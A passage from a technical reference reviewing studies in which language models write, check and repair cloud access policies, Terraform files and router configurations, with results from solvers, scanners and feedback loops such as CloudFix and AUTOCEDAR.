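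Grok 3, a model from xAI, did best, with 93.7% of its rebuilt policies equivalent to the originals. About 37 were not equivalent. The test recorded only whether each rebuilt policy matched its original, so those that didn't match may have allowed too much access, too little, or both.

The other results depend heavily on the type of model. Models that answer without first reasoning through the problem scored between 15.4% and 45.8%. For reasoning models, Vatsa and colleagues give two ranges, 86.4–93.7% and 36.0–93.7%. These are compatible only if the first range leaves out Claude, which they call an outlier because it described policies well but rebuilt them badly. Claude would then have scored 36.0%, less than the best non-reasoning model.

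In another test, each model received the original policy and 20 requests, and had to predict which of them the policy would allow. Half should have been allowed and half denied, so guessing would score about 50%. Reasoning models scored between 59.1% and 67.9%, with Grok 3 again the best.

It seems odd that a model could rebuild 94% of policies exactly and still get a third of these predictions wrong. An example from the same paper suggests why. A musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics, and writes a policy with two statements:

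```
Allow  everyone to read every file
Deny   everyone from reading any file except
       mp3s/A1/*.mp3  and  lyrics/A1/*.txt
```

A model can describe each statement in turn and later convert each description back into JSON, producing an equivalent policy without ever working out which files the public can read. Predicting the result for `mp3s/A2/song.mp3` requires combining the statements. The first allows the request, the second denies it because the file isn't among the exceptions, and the deny takes precedence. So careful copying probably explains much of the 93.7%, and a developer who describes a policy loosely should expect a worse result.

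The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of reviewing a policy by asking the model to explain it. Vatsa and colleagues had each model describe its rebuilt policy, then used a separate program to score how similar the description was to the first one. Reasoning models scored between 90.7% and 96.0%, even though the policies themselves matched much less consistently. A summary can therefore be reassuring even when the policy allows the wrong requests, so the paper also introduces a tool that bases its summaries on the policy's formula.

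### What GPT-4 did with looser instructions

The GPT-4 results in the earlier study by Vatsa and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but the study shows how much the wording of a request matters. For 47 policies, a software engineer wrote a loose description in English, such as "Requests by Alice to read objects in the public bucket should be allowed." Most of the policies GPT-4 wrote from these descriptions allowed some requests they should have refused and refused others they should have allowed. The main cause was that GPT-4 made the policies too broad where the descriptions were vague.

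The engineer then restated the same 47 requirements in a fixed format, with lines like `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`. GPT-4 did much better with these, but the engineer had already done a good part of the work of writing the policy.

In a third test, GPT-4 wrote policies from lists of individual requests to allow or deny, and the policies handled 83.8% of the requests correctly on average. The lists had between 30 and 150 requests to allow and only 5 to 20 to deny. On a list in the middle of those ranges, a policy that allowed everything would score about 88%, which is higher than GPT-4's average.

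### What the scanners count

Scanners are the easiest way to grade a large amount of generated code because, unlike the two solver tests, they don't need a correct policy as a starting point. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, used two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on Terraform files that seven models wrote in May 2026. The 17 tasks involved storage buckets, encryption keys and networks. Each model produced 510 files from prompts that gave no security instructions, general instructions or detailed instructions. The detailed prompts named the scanners' own checks and the settings each check requires.

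The table gives the share of files with valid Terraform across all prompts, then the share of valid files that passed each scanner under the detailed prompts:

| Model | Valid Terraform | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 0% | 7.3% |
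| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |

Vargas and colleagues call the first model Claude Opus 4, but they list the identifier for the later Opus 4.5, `claude-opus-4-5`. The last four are small, publicly downloadable models that were already old in 2026. The scanner results come from only 14 files for CodeLlama and 10 for Magicoder.

The two figures for Claude describe the same 134 files. Nearly all of them passed Trivy, but more than three-quarters failed Checkov. Part of the difference comes from the settings. A file failed Checkov if it broke any of the scanner's AWS rules, however minor, whereas Trivy's least severe findings didn't count.

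The content of the rules matters more. Across all the models, files written under the detailed prompts most often failed a check that requires a bucket to send notifications when its contents change (583 failures). The next most common failures were of checks that require a copy of the bucket in another region (534) and logs of network traffic (229). These can all be sensible precautions, but leaving them out doesn't make a bucket more open to strangers. A second copy also costs money, and some companies aren't allowed to keep their data in another region. Most of these failures are therefore not cases of too much or too little access.

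The pass rates are also hard to interpret. Claude's 92.5% on Trivy depends on a prompt that listed what the scanner would look for. Without any security instructions, only four of Claude's files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov. The pass rates also leave out files that weren't valid Terraform. If those count as failures, Claude's pass rates under the detailed prompts fall to 18% on Checkov and 73% on Trivy.

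GPT-5.4 passed the Trivy scanner 51 times with general instructions but only 24 times with detailed ones. Vargas and colleagues explain that the longer prompt led it to produce more elaborate designs, such as encrypted logs with their own keys, and that Trivy couldn't follow the references between the parts. Some of the failures may reflect the scanner's limits. In other files, GPT-5.4 made a key and a log depend on each other, which Terraform can't build because each would have to exist before the other.

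Vargas and colleagues did not test whether a file did what the prompt asked. A file that left out the requested subnet could still pass both scanners, and it would contain fewer settings that could be wrong.

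## What happens when the checker's answer goes back to the model?

A failed check normally stops a change and leaves a person to fix it. A program can instead send the result back to the model, ask for a new draft and check it, repeating until a draft passes or the attempts run out. Counterexample-guided synthesis, which is older than language models, uses the same kind of loop. One program proposes a solution, a solver finds a case where it fails, and the next proposal has to handle that case as well. When a language model makes the proposals, success depends heavily on what the checker's message contains.

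### The router experiments

In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried returning the checker's answer to the model for routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. They called the method "verified prompt programming".

In the first task, GPT-4 translated a Cisco router's configuration file into the format used by Juniper, another manufacturer. Batfish checked the syntax, and a tool called Campion compared the translation's behaviour with the original's. The original file served as the specification, so nobody had to write one. Fixed templates turned each finding into an English sentence saying, for example, that the original accepts a certain route but the translation rejects it. After about 20 automatic prompts and two written by a person, neither tool found any more errors.

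The second task was a network of seven routers that connected a customer to several internet providers. The customer and the providers had to be able to reach each other, but the providers could not be allowed to reach one another through this network. GPT-4 needed 12 automatic prompts and two human ones. The team had no access to GPT-4's programming interface, so they pasted in every prompt by hand. The study's counts come from only one file and one network, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

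It also shows that a counterexample can be useless. The team first gave GPT-4 the rule for the whole network. When a draft broke the rule, they gave it an example of a packet that got through. GPT-4 kept switching between wrong strategies because the example didn't show which router's file was at fault. The team then gave each router its own rule so that the checker could identify the router and the filter to change, and this worked better.

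GPT-4 couldn't correct one error even after Batfish produced a counterexample. A filter had to drop every route that carried any of four labels, but GPT-4 wrote it to drop only routes that carried all four. GPT-4 fixed the filter only after a person told it to put each label in a separate clause.

### Why "failed" is not enough

In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) ran the clearest test of what the feedback should contain. They built a set of written access requirements, each with several checks that a Cedar policy must pass. Most of the checks set upper or lower limits on what the policy allows, and a solver tests them against all possible requests.

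Without feedback, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 nearly always wrote valid Cedar, but only 34% and 31% of their policies passed every check. Both models broke upper limits more often than lower ones, so their usual mistake was to allow too much. (GPT-5.5 generated the checks and people reviewed only a sample, so some of the failures may be errors in the checks.)

Zhou and colleagues tested repair with two smaller Qwen models that they had already trained on correct policies. When a policy failed, one version of the prompt reported only the failure. The other described each failed check and included a counterexample if the solver had produced one.

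| Policies that pass every check | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| first attempt | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| after a retry that reports only failure | 45.3% | 50.4% |
| after one repair with details | 64.0% | 73.6% |
| after two repairs with details | 67.7% | 76.8% |

Further training changed the starting points slightly, but across all the trained versions one detailed repair still added 19 to 31 percentage points, compared with 2 to 7 for a bare retry.

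A bare failure doesn't show whether the policy allows too much or too little. As Vatsa and colleagues point out, the model may then loosen a policy that is already too loose. Naming the failed check shows the model whether to tighten or loosen the policy, and a concrete request gives it a case to trace through the rules. The experiment always supplied descriptions and counterexamples together, so it doesn't show which helps more. AWS's custom policy checks identify a faulty statement but don't provide a request.

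### How CloudFix repairs a policy

*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) presents a repair loop for AWS access policies. The user supplies a faulty policy, a list of requests it must allow and a list of requests it must deny.

CloudFix first checks whether the policy decides every request correctly. It uses Quacky to translate the policy and the requests into formulas, which the solver Z3 then checks. If every decision is correct, the policy needs no repair.

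Otherwise CloudFix looks for the statement behind each wrong decision. It distinguishes three kinds of fault, shown here with the invoice policy from the start of this reference:

| Fault | How CloudFix finds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| an allow statement admits a request that should fail | it tests each allow statement as if it were the whole policy | uploads to `invoices/2019/` should fail, but the first statement allows them |
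| a deny statement blocks a request that should succeed | it adds each deny statement to a policy that allows everything | uploads to `invoices/archive/` should succeed, but the third statement denies them |
| no statement allows a request that should succeed | it finds no deny statement to blame | reading `invoices/march.pdf` should succeed, but nothing allows it |

The prompt to the model contains the policy, both lists, and a report that matches each wrong decision with the statements responsible. It also gives the round number and the share of requests the policy currently gets right. The model writes a complete new policy, and CloudFix validates it in the same way. The loop ends when every decision is correct. If some are still wrong after five rounds, CloudFix stops and returns the best policy it has found.

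### Results on 282 policies

Hall and colleagues took 282 faulty policies from AWS's user forum. Real request logs are private, so a program generated requests from the actions and resources in each policy, then altered some of them so that the policy would decide them wrongly. The baseline used the same loop, policy and lists but no fault report, so any difference between the two comes from the report and not from the extra attempts.

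With CodeLlama 7B, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, the results were:

| Requests in the lists | Fully repaired, baseline | Fully repaired, with fault report | Average rounds, baseline | Average rounds, with fault report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

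The fault report helps a lot at 10 and 30 requests and much less at 20, a dip that Hall and colleagues don't explain. At 50 requests the loop hardly works with or without the report. Seven policies passed, each with only one statement.

Average accuracy is much higher than the share of full repairs. With 30 requests and the fault report, the final policies decided 92.3% of requests correctly, but nearly half of the policies still got at least one wrong. The share of full repairs matters more for access control, because a single wrong decision may expose sensitive data such as payroll records.

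The choice of model made an even bigger difference than the fault report. With 30 requests and the report, CodeLlama fully repaired 54.3% of the policies, Granite 13.8%, DeepSeek-Coder 13.1% and Llama 3.2 6.7%. All four are small models, chosen partly because hardware was limited and partly to show that a company could repair its policies without sending them to an outside provider. Current commercial models would probably do far better, but the fault report might then help less.

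In a final test on ten policies, GPT-5 wrote the request lists from forum users' descriptions of their problems. Policies repaired with the fault report handled 86.4% of requests correctly, and those repaired without it handled 85.2%, practically no difference. GPT-5 also had access to the corrected policy, which a real user wouldn't have, when it wrote the lists.

### A list of requests is not a limit

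When CloudFix reports success, its proof covers only the listed requests. Each request specifies the principal, action, resource and context, so the solver has nothing to search for. An ordinary policy simulator could do the same job, but Hall and colleagues use a solver to avoid depending on a simulator.

An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how much can slip through. At one company, only finance managers may issue payments, and never outside business hours. Someone must also have approved the invoice first, except when the manager is on the corporate network. Here is a natural attempt at the policy, in simplified form:

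```
permit  if  finance manager AND business hours AND invoice approved
permit  if  finance manager AND on corporate network
```

Suppose the company checks it against four requests, all from finance managers:

| Business hours? | Corporate network? | Invoice approved? | Required | Policy's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny |
| yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
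| no | no | yes | deny | deny |

The policy passes even though its second rule doesn't mention business hours. A manager on the corporate network can issue a payment at three in the morning, even for an invoice that nobody has approved. The list looks thorough because each of the three conditions changes the answer for at least one entry, but it misses this case.

A reference policy can set an upper limit on what the generated policy may allow. If the reference policy allows payments only during business hours and the generated policy lets a manager make one at night, the solver finds that payment as a counterexample. One correct repair is to add a rule that forbids all payments outside business hours. Once the solver finds no more counterexamples, the business-hours part of the requirement holds for every possible request.

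Someone could list all eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions, but an AWS policy has too many combinations to list, because file names alone can take too many values. Adding each newly discovered mistake to the list helps only with that one request, unless the model generalises from it.

Hall and colleagues tested whether repaired policies also work on requests the model has not seen. They gave the model groups of similar requests, such as reads of `data1` and `data2`, then tried the repaired policies on 15 unseen variants. The policies decided 84.9% of these correctly when the model had received the fault report and 79.9% when it had not. This is a good test for repairs that are too narrow, such as a policy that names each file separately, but it wouldn't reveal a repair that also opened an unrelated bucket.

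The loop does not require a finite list of requests. AUTOCEDAR, by Vatsa and colleagues, runs its loop against upper and lower limits that cover all requests. But someone has to supply those limits, whereas a frustrated user can write down a list of requests in a few minutes.

### When the checker is a scanner

Teams that already use a scanner can feed its warnings back to a model without writing either limits or lists. *IaC-Guard-V* tests this on 50 Terraform files and 20 files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. All 70 come from the test suite of the scanner Checkov, and each one breaks a different rule. A repair has to pass three gates:

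- Checkov can still parse the file.
- The original warning is gone.
- There are no new warnings.

The framework also measures how much of the file the model changed, but this doesn't affect the result.

Checkov warned that a Terraform file left a virtual machine's disk unencrypted. On its first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a valid file that turned off the machine's public internet address but still left the disk unencrypted. Turning off the address is often a sensible precaution, and a hurried reviewer might well accept the change. Checkov repeated its warning, and the model added the encryption on its second attempt.

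Such failures were common. On the Terraform files, every repair was valid Terraform, yet between half and two-thirds of those made in a single attempt failed a gate:

| Terraform repairs that pass all gates | Plain request | Request that names the rule | Up to two retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

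The models did worse when the request named the rule and the affected resource than when it asked them to fix the file's security problem without saying what it was. *IaC-Guard-V* suggests that they focused on the named resource and missed others in the same file with the same fault, which Checkov still reported. The more detailed request also required the answer in JSON, which can introduce errors. So a precise fault report can mislead the model if it covers less of the file than the check does.

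The first attempt in the loop uses the request that names the rule. For Opus, 17 of the 50 files passed on the first attempt, 28 more on the second and one on the third. But the study had no retry in which the model was told only that it had failed, so unlike the test by Zhou and colleagues, it can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of another attempt. The 20 Kubernetes files were easier. Both Claude models repaired all of them with every method, while Llama repaired 45% with a plain request and 100% with feedback.

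Passing these gates means that Checkov no longer reports a violation, which is much weaker than a proof about who has access. A repair could pass all three by deleting the flagged resource from a file that contains several.

Syntax checks have the same weakness. Mostofa and colleagues fed each policy language's validation errors back to a model until 99–100% of the policies were valid. In tests that other models derived from the same code, the policies' decisions were right 82–87% of the time for Cedar and 76–80% for Rego, another policy language. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), a syntax checker corrected 87.5% of a model's syntax errors within five rounds, but no configuration was correct with that checker alone. The model lacked facts about the existing network that error messages could not supply. Accuracy rose to 77% once the system gave the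 model a plain-English description of the relevant devices.

Khan and colleagues try to measure what each checker contributes. In their system, several model-driven agents write Terraform together, and each draft goes through checks that include security rules, a price estimate and a trial deployment. With GPT-5, the system scores 74.0 out of 100 on a benchmark of Terraform tasks. The score falls to 61.5 without the security checker and to 56.9 without the trial deployment. However, the caption of the main results table describes the system's scores, including the 74.0, as "placeholder values". Real scores like these would be good evidence that checking helps, but it is best not to rely on them until the paper explains the caption.

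### Rounds, money and repairs that never pass

Sending the checker's answer back to the model costs little. In *IaC-Guard-V*, feedback raised the cost of a successful repair by Opus from 2.9 to 4.7 cents and the average time from 6 to 15 seconds. For Llama, the cost rose from about 0.1 to 0.2 cents. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a Cedar policy through a coding agent costs about 6 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 14 cents with Claude Opus 5, so several rounds would still cost less than a dollar.

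CloudFix was slower because it ran on modest hardware. With the fault report, a repair took 2 to 22 minutes on average, depending on the number of requests. The solver accounted for at most 0.3% of that time, so checking every draft adds almost no delay.

Later rounds of repair add little. The third attempt in *IaC-Guard-V* added about two percentage points on average, and the second detailed repair in the test by Zhou and colleagues added three to five. Some repairs never pass. In older forms of counterexample-guided synthesis, each counterexample permanently rules out the solutions that fail on it. A language model has no such restriction and, as Vatsa and colleagues note, can repeat an old mistake in its next draft. GPT-4 did this in the router experiments, where it also sometimes broke the syntax while repairing the behaviour.

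Feedback can make things worse. Sonnet repaired three Terraform files after a plain request but not in the loop, because the warning about its first attempt led it to overcorrect. The loop still repaired more files overall, including 15 that the plain request didn't.

With 50 requests, the model in CloudFix dropped conditions on network addresses, replaced the real principal with an invented one, or repeatedly produced broken JSON until it ran out of space.

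Sometimes the check is at fault. In two of the Terraform files, Checkov kept reporting a violation of the rule because of other resources in the file, so even a correct repair of the intended resource counted as a failure. A model has no way to distinguish this from its own mistake, so it may keep changing a part that was already right.

A loop therefore needs a limit on rounds and a person to take over when it reaches that limit. CloudFix returns its best policy even if some of the policy's decisions are still wrong, so a pipeline that uses CloudFix has to check whether the repair succeeded before deploying the policy.

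## Who decides what a particular application's policy should allow?

Every repair loop needs something to check its drafts against. The router experiments used the original file, and CloudFix used two lists of requests. A new application usually has neither. AWS could write the rule against public access once for all its customers, but other rules can rightly differ from one hospital to another. AWS can't know whether the receptionists at a particular hospital should see test results, or how long a doctor who moves to another ward should keep access to former patients.

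The people who know what an application's policy should allow have often not written it down. In their paper on AUTOCEDAR, Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were the most frequently named problem. So "simple and agreed" describes the rule about public access well, but not the rest of a typical policy.

### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

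An administrator who has stated exactly which requests should succeed doesn't need a language model to write the policy, because an ordinary program can compile her statement into one. If her statement leaves cases open, there is no correct answer to compare the model's policy with. Vatsa and colleagues, who ran the round-trip test described earlier, call this the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. They conclude that language models can't reliably write correct policies.

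The half about complete specifications is largely true. To test AUTOCEDAR, its developers needed 200 policies that were certain to be correct, and they got them by running a conventional compiler on structured descriptions. The harder step comes before compiling, when someone has to turn a page of loose English into the structured description, and a model might help with that.

The half about ambiguity goes too far, because a specification can be definite about some requests and silent about others. Let L be the set of requests that a policy must allow and U the set that it may allow. A policy P is acceptable if it lies between them:

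```
L  ⊆  P  ⊆  U
```

In a complete specification, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the same. Suppose the hospital has decided only that doctors must be able to read their own patients' records and that nobody outside the hospital may read any. A solver can prove that a policy meets both requirements for every possible request. Receptionists' access falls between the two limits, so the paradox fully applies to them, because no check can show that the model's choice was wrong. The public-access check has only an upper limit, and the new-access check uses the old policy as its upper limit.

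With partial limits, the paradox therefore applies only to the requests nobody has decided. The limits don't determine who should decide those, and a model drafting the limits could misread the English as easily as one drafting the policy.

### From six sentences to a set of limits

AUTOCEDAR has a reviewer approve the specification in small pieces before the model writes any policy. The reviewer can be a person or another model. In the example that Vatsa and colleagues use, a musician shares a new album through a web app. The document has six sentences, reworded slightly here:

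```
1  (an introduction that contains no rule)
2  Anything not described here is denied.
3  Members of the band may download any track.
4  The producer may also download any track.
5  Nobody may download a track under embargo.
6  Fans may stream a track after its release.
```

The model starts by proposing a schema, which is Cedar's term for the types of user and object in an application, their attributes and the possible actions. The choice of schema affects who gets access. If the schema gives each user a text field for their role, sentence 3 becomes "the role is band member", and a member of any other band on the site can download the album. In the published run, Claude Haiku 5.5 instead linked each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members, so the rule covers only this band. If the reviewer had approved the text field, no later check could have found the mistake,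 because all the later checks use the same schema.

The model then identifies which sentences apply to which action. Sentence 4 could let the producer download without being in the band, or it could narrow sentence 3 so that a user must be both in the band and the producer. The word "also" in sentence 4 suggests the first reading. AUTOCEDAR must also determine whether the document lists every permitted case. Sentence 2 settles that here, but if a document leaves it unclear, AUTOCEDAR prompts the reviewer for an answer.

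Finally, the model writes each sentence as a short condition in Cedar. AUTOCEDAR rejects conditions that can't be right, such as one that allows every request or none, and shows the reviewer the rest in plain English next to the original sentence. The approved conditions for the album were, in simplified form:

```
c3   the user is in track.album.band.members
c4   user.isProducer
c5   NOT track.underEmbargo
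c6   user.isFan AND track.isReleased
```

AUTOCEDAR calculates the limits from these without using the model. It calls a lower limit a floor and an upper limit a ceiling:

```
download   floor A   =  c3 AND c5
           floor B   =  c4 AND c5
           ceiling   =  floor A OR floor B

stream     floor C   =  c6
           ceiling   =  floor C
```

Sentence 2 makes the list exhaustive, so the floors and the ceiling fully determine what the policy must allow and deny for these two actions. Without that sentence, the embargo would be the only ceiling on downloads, and a policy that let fans download other tracks would pass.

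The checking is done by Cedar's symbolic compiler, which translates Cedar policies into formulas and passes them to the solver cvc5. For a draft policy P, the checks on downloads ask whether any request satisfies one of these formulas:

```
download AND P AND NOT ceiling      (P allows too much)
floor A AND NOT P                   (P refuses a band member)
floor B AND NOT P                   (P refuses the producer)
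```

All three have to be unsatisfiable. The album has seven checks in total, counting those on streaming and one per action that the policy can't cause a runtime error. The model's first draft passed them all. To show what a failure looks like, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from the draft. The compiler returned a counterexample in which a producer who isn't in the band downloads a track under embargo. AUTOCEDAR put the counterexample in a message telling the model to tighten the policy. The model can't change the limits at this stage, so it can't pass by weakening them.

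The approved condition for sentence 4 uses `user.isProducer`, which is true of anyone marked as a producer, so the producer of a different album can download this one. The schema avoided this mistake for band members. In this run, a model reviewed and approved the condition, and the policy then passed because the checks assume the condition is correct.

Vatsa and colleagues use the same condition to show how corrections work. If a reviewer decides that sentence 4 covers only the producer of this album, AUTOCEDAR sends only that sentence back to the model, adds a producer to each album in the schema, and recalculates the limits. The other approvals stand. The paper treats this as a later decision by the reviewer, though most musicians would probably see it as fixing a bug.

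AUTOCEDAR also leaves some actions unchecked, because it sets limits only for actions that the document allows or restricts. If the app had an action for deleting tracks and the draft let fans use it, no check would fail, even though sentence 2 forbids it.

### When the limits are wrong

AUTOCEDAR's developers tested policy writing and limit writing separately. To test policy writing, they built CedarBench, which has 221 tasks that each come with a schema and limits. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both produced a passing policy for every task, in about two drafts on average and for less than five cents each. This is strong evidence that a model can satisfy the limits it is given.

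The model's draft isn't strictly needed, though, for limits that AUTOCEDAR calculates itself. Each floor is already a valid Cedar rule, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors gives a policy that passes every check. The model's search matters for limits from other sources, such as CedarBench tasks that require at least one request from a group to succeed without specifying which one. So the first half of the paradox applies to AUTOCEDAR too, and the model's main contribution is helping to write the specification.

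To test that contribution, Vatsa and colleagues used the 200 correct policies, each paired with a requirement in English. GPT-6-Luna either wrote a policy directly or worked through AUTOCEDAR. Both methods received the correct schema.

| | Direct generation | AUTOCEDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Policies completed | 200 | 197 |
| Equivalent to the correct policy | 132 (66%) | 178 (89%) |

This is a large improvement, but 19 of the 197 completed policies, about one in ten, still made wrong decisions, usually by allowing too much. The solver had proved that all 197 met their limits, but in those 19 cases the limits themselves were wrong. In 16 cases a floor required access that the correct policy denies, in two a ceiling excluded access that it allows, and one case had both faults. When a floor requires too much access, a draft that correctly denies the extra access fails the check, and the model is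 told to loosen the draft.

Real requirements are probably harder than these, because a model wrote each English text from a complete structured description. Vatsa and colleagues also used three existing sets of requirements, for course registration, conference reviewing and health records, where each method had to create its own schema. Of 316 test requests, AUTOCEDAR's schemas could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the schemas could express 253 and the policies decided 109 correctly. Most of AUTOCEDAR's failures were requests its schemas could not express.

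Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AUTOCEDAR with people as reviewers. In a separate study, 14 people compared its policies with directly generated ones and preferred AUTOCEDAR's in 82 of 98 answers, but they were judging finished policies, not approving conditions. A careful reviewer might catch `isProducer`, but a tired one might approve it with everything else, especially in a long document. The conference requirements alone led to 79 checks in one run.

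How AUTOCEDAR handles disagreements also depends on whether the reviewer is a person or a model. If a human reviewer still objects to the model's reading of the document after three rounds, AUTOCEDAR stops and reports the open objections. If the reviewer is a model, a second model from a different family judges the objections, and the run can often continue. The automatic version can therefore settle a question about what the owner intended without any person answering it.

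Some of this review can be automated with less risk. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that translates each generated rule back and compares it with the original sentence. The system found 94.6% of the errors of meaning that the researchers had planted and 26 of 31 real ones. This helps when a rule departs from a clear sentence, but not when the sentence is ambiguous.

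### Asking about one case at a time

An owner who can't write a complete specification can often say at once whether a particular request should succeed. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in Clarify, a prototype for updating router configurations.

In these configurations, the first rule that matches a route decides what happens to it. The user describes a new rule in English, and GPT-4 writes both the rule and a short formal summary. Once the user confirms the summary, Batfish checks the rule against it. A correct rule can still do the wrong thing if it is in the wrong place. In one example, the user wants to accept routes that carry a certain label and lead to a certain block of addresses, but an existing rule rejects all routes that have passed through a particular network. Some routes match both rules, and the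 router accepts them if the new rule comes first but rejects them if it comes last.

The user's request does not specify where a new rule should go among the existing rules it overlaps. Clarify uses Batfish to find a route that is treated differently when the rule is in two different places, shows the user both outcomes and asks which is right. When there are many overlapping rules, the proposed method starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining positions after each answer. A new rule that overlaps 100 existing ones has 101 possible positions, so seven questions are enough.

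Such questions are needed in practice. In a large cloud provider's network, Mondal and colleagues found that 69 of 237 lists of traffic rules contained rules that conflict on some packets, and 48 of those lists had more than 20 such conflicts. The evidence that Clarify meets this need is much weaker. The prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list. Its one test, which Mondal and colleagues call "a toy demonstration", used an artificial network in which the user made 17 choices across three routers.

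Clarify doesn't handle cloud access policies, and the order of statements doesn't matter in those policies. But the same kind of question could resolve an ambiguous sentence. For sentence 4 of the album document, a program could write one policy for each reading and use a solver to find a request on which they differ. The solver might return a request from a producer who isn't in the band to download a track with no embargo. The musician could answer yes or no without seeing any Cedar.

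This partly avoids the paradox, because the owner's answers supply the missing parts of the specification as they are needed. But it works only for ambiguities that someone has noticed. The solver can compare two readings but can't generate the second one, and nobody asked whether "the producer" meant any producer.

### Showing people what a policy allows

A tool can describe everything the finished policy allows, instead of asking about selected cases, and leave the owner to spot what shouldn't be there. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers built PolicySummarizer for this purpose, and it describes the resources a policy gives access to, such as the files in a bucket.

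The tool turns the policy's formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the names of the permitted resources, then converts the automaton into a regular expression. This expression is exact but unreadable. For the musician's policy in the earlier round-trip example, which publishes some songs and lyrics, it had over 4,000 characters. A language model then rewrites the expression in a shorter form, which in this case described files under `mp3s/A1/` whose names end in "mp3" and files under `lyrics/A1/` whose names end in "txt".

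The model might get this wrong, so PolicySummarizer counts the names that match each version, up to a fixed length, and calculates how far they overlap:

```
similarity  =  names that match both versions
               --------------------------------
               names that match at least one
```

If the similarity is below a threshold the user sets, the tool returns the long version instead. This check is necessary because, on 546 AWS policies, the model's version matched exactly in 497 cases but had practically no overlap in 27. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for important reviews. With a lower threshold, a summary could leave out the one file that matters and still score well, because every name counts equally.

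In a study of 41 students and software engineers, participants first answered questions from the raw JSON and then answered the same questions with the tool:

| Task | Correct with JSON | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| list everything a policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| name an allowed file outside one bucket | 71% | 85% |
| say which access a change adds | 44% | 95% |
| say which access a change removes | 39% | 93% |

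The rise from 39% to 93% is weaker evidence for the tool than it appears. The change had rewritten the policy without affecting access, so the right answer was "none", which an ordinary solver comparison would have shown immediately. The first task is better evidence. Its policy had several narrow statements and one broad one that allowed access to every bucket, and a summary makes the broad one obvious.

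Participants had also seen each policy once before using the tool. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone could have raised the 39% to at most about 70%, so the tool probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

The summaries leave out who gets access and what they can do, although Vatsa and colleagues say the method could be extended to cover both. An owner would see the same list of files whether one colleague or anyone at all could read them. The study asked participants questions with a single right answer. It shows that people can find out what a policy allows, which they need to know before they can judge it, but no participant had to decide what their own application should allow.

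### Inferring the answer from the code

Much of what an application should allow may already be visible in its code, even if no one has written a specification. Reparo, the tool by Mostofa and colleagues, searches source code, comments and documentation for these rules. In one of their examples, an online bookstore, the documentation says that publishers can view their own books but doesn't define "own". The schema gives each book an owner, and a line of Python sets the owner to the publisher's user name. Together, these give the rule that a publisher may view a book if they are its owner.

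One model writes the policy from this material. A second model, from a different company, reads the same material and writes test requests with the expected decisions, such as "William views a book that William owns: allow". For Cedar applications, neither model sees the rules in the developers' existing policy, because such policies are often faulty. The process takes about five minutes and costs between $0.55 and $1.57 per application.

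The Cedar policies agreed with 82–87% of the expected decisions. Agreement was 98% or higher for OpenFGA, a language whose rules mostly depend on one or two relationships between users and objects. Two people reviewed a sample of 390 tests and judged between 91.5% and 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language. Policies and tests this accurate are a useful start for an application with no specification.

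Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two models still isn't proof, because both work from the same evidence and can make the same mistake. If a developer forgot to check who owns an invoice, and the documentation doesn't mention it, both models may conclude that any customer can read any invoice, because the code allows it, even though the application's owner doesn't want that.

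Tests from a single model also exercised only 56% to 70% of the Cedar rules, so an error in the remaining rules would go unnoticed. When a test disagrees with the policy, Reparo first has the model recheck the test. In the bookstore, one test's expected result was a denial, but the policy allowed the request. The model reread the code, found a comment that gave this user access to this book, and changed the expected result. That was reasonable if the comment reflects a real decision and not something a developer once needed for a demonstration.

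In a photo-sharing application, two models agreed on a change that nobody requested. The developers' policy let one named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The new policy let any logged-in user view it, and it passed every test. Mostofa and colleagues count this as a sensible generalisation, and the album's name suggests they are right, but the same reasoning could open an album that its owner meant to share with one friend. A comparison with the old policy would have flagged the new access for a person to approve.

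### Plain-language policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS already sells a service that turns English into Cedar policies. The service is a feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running AI agents, and became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The policies control which tools an agent may use, and a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call unless a policy allows it.

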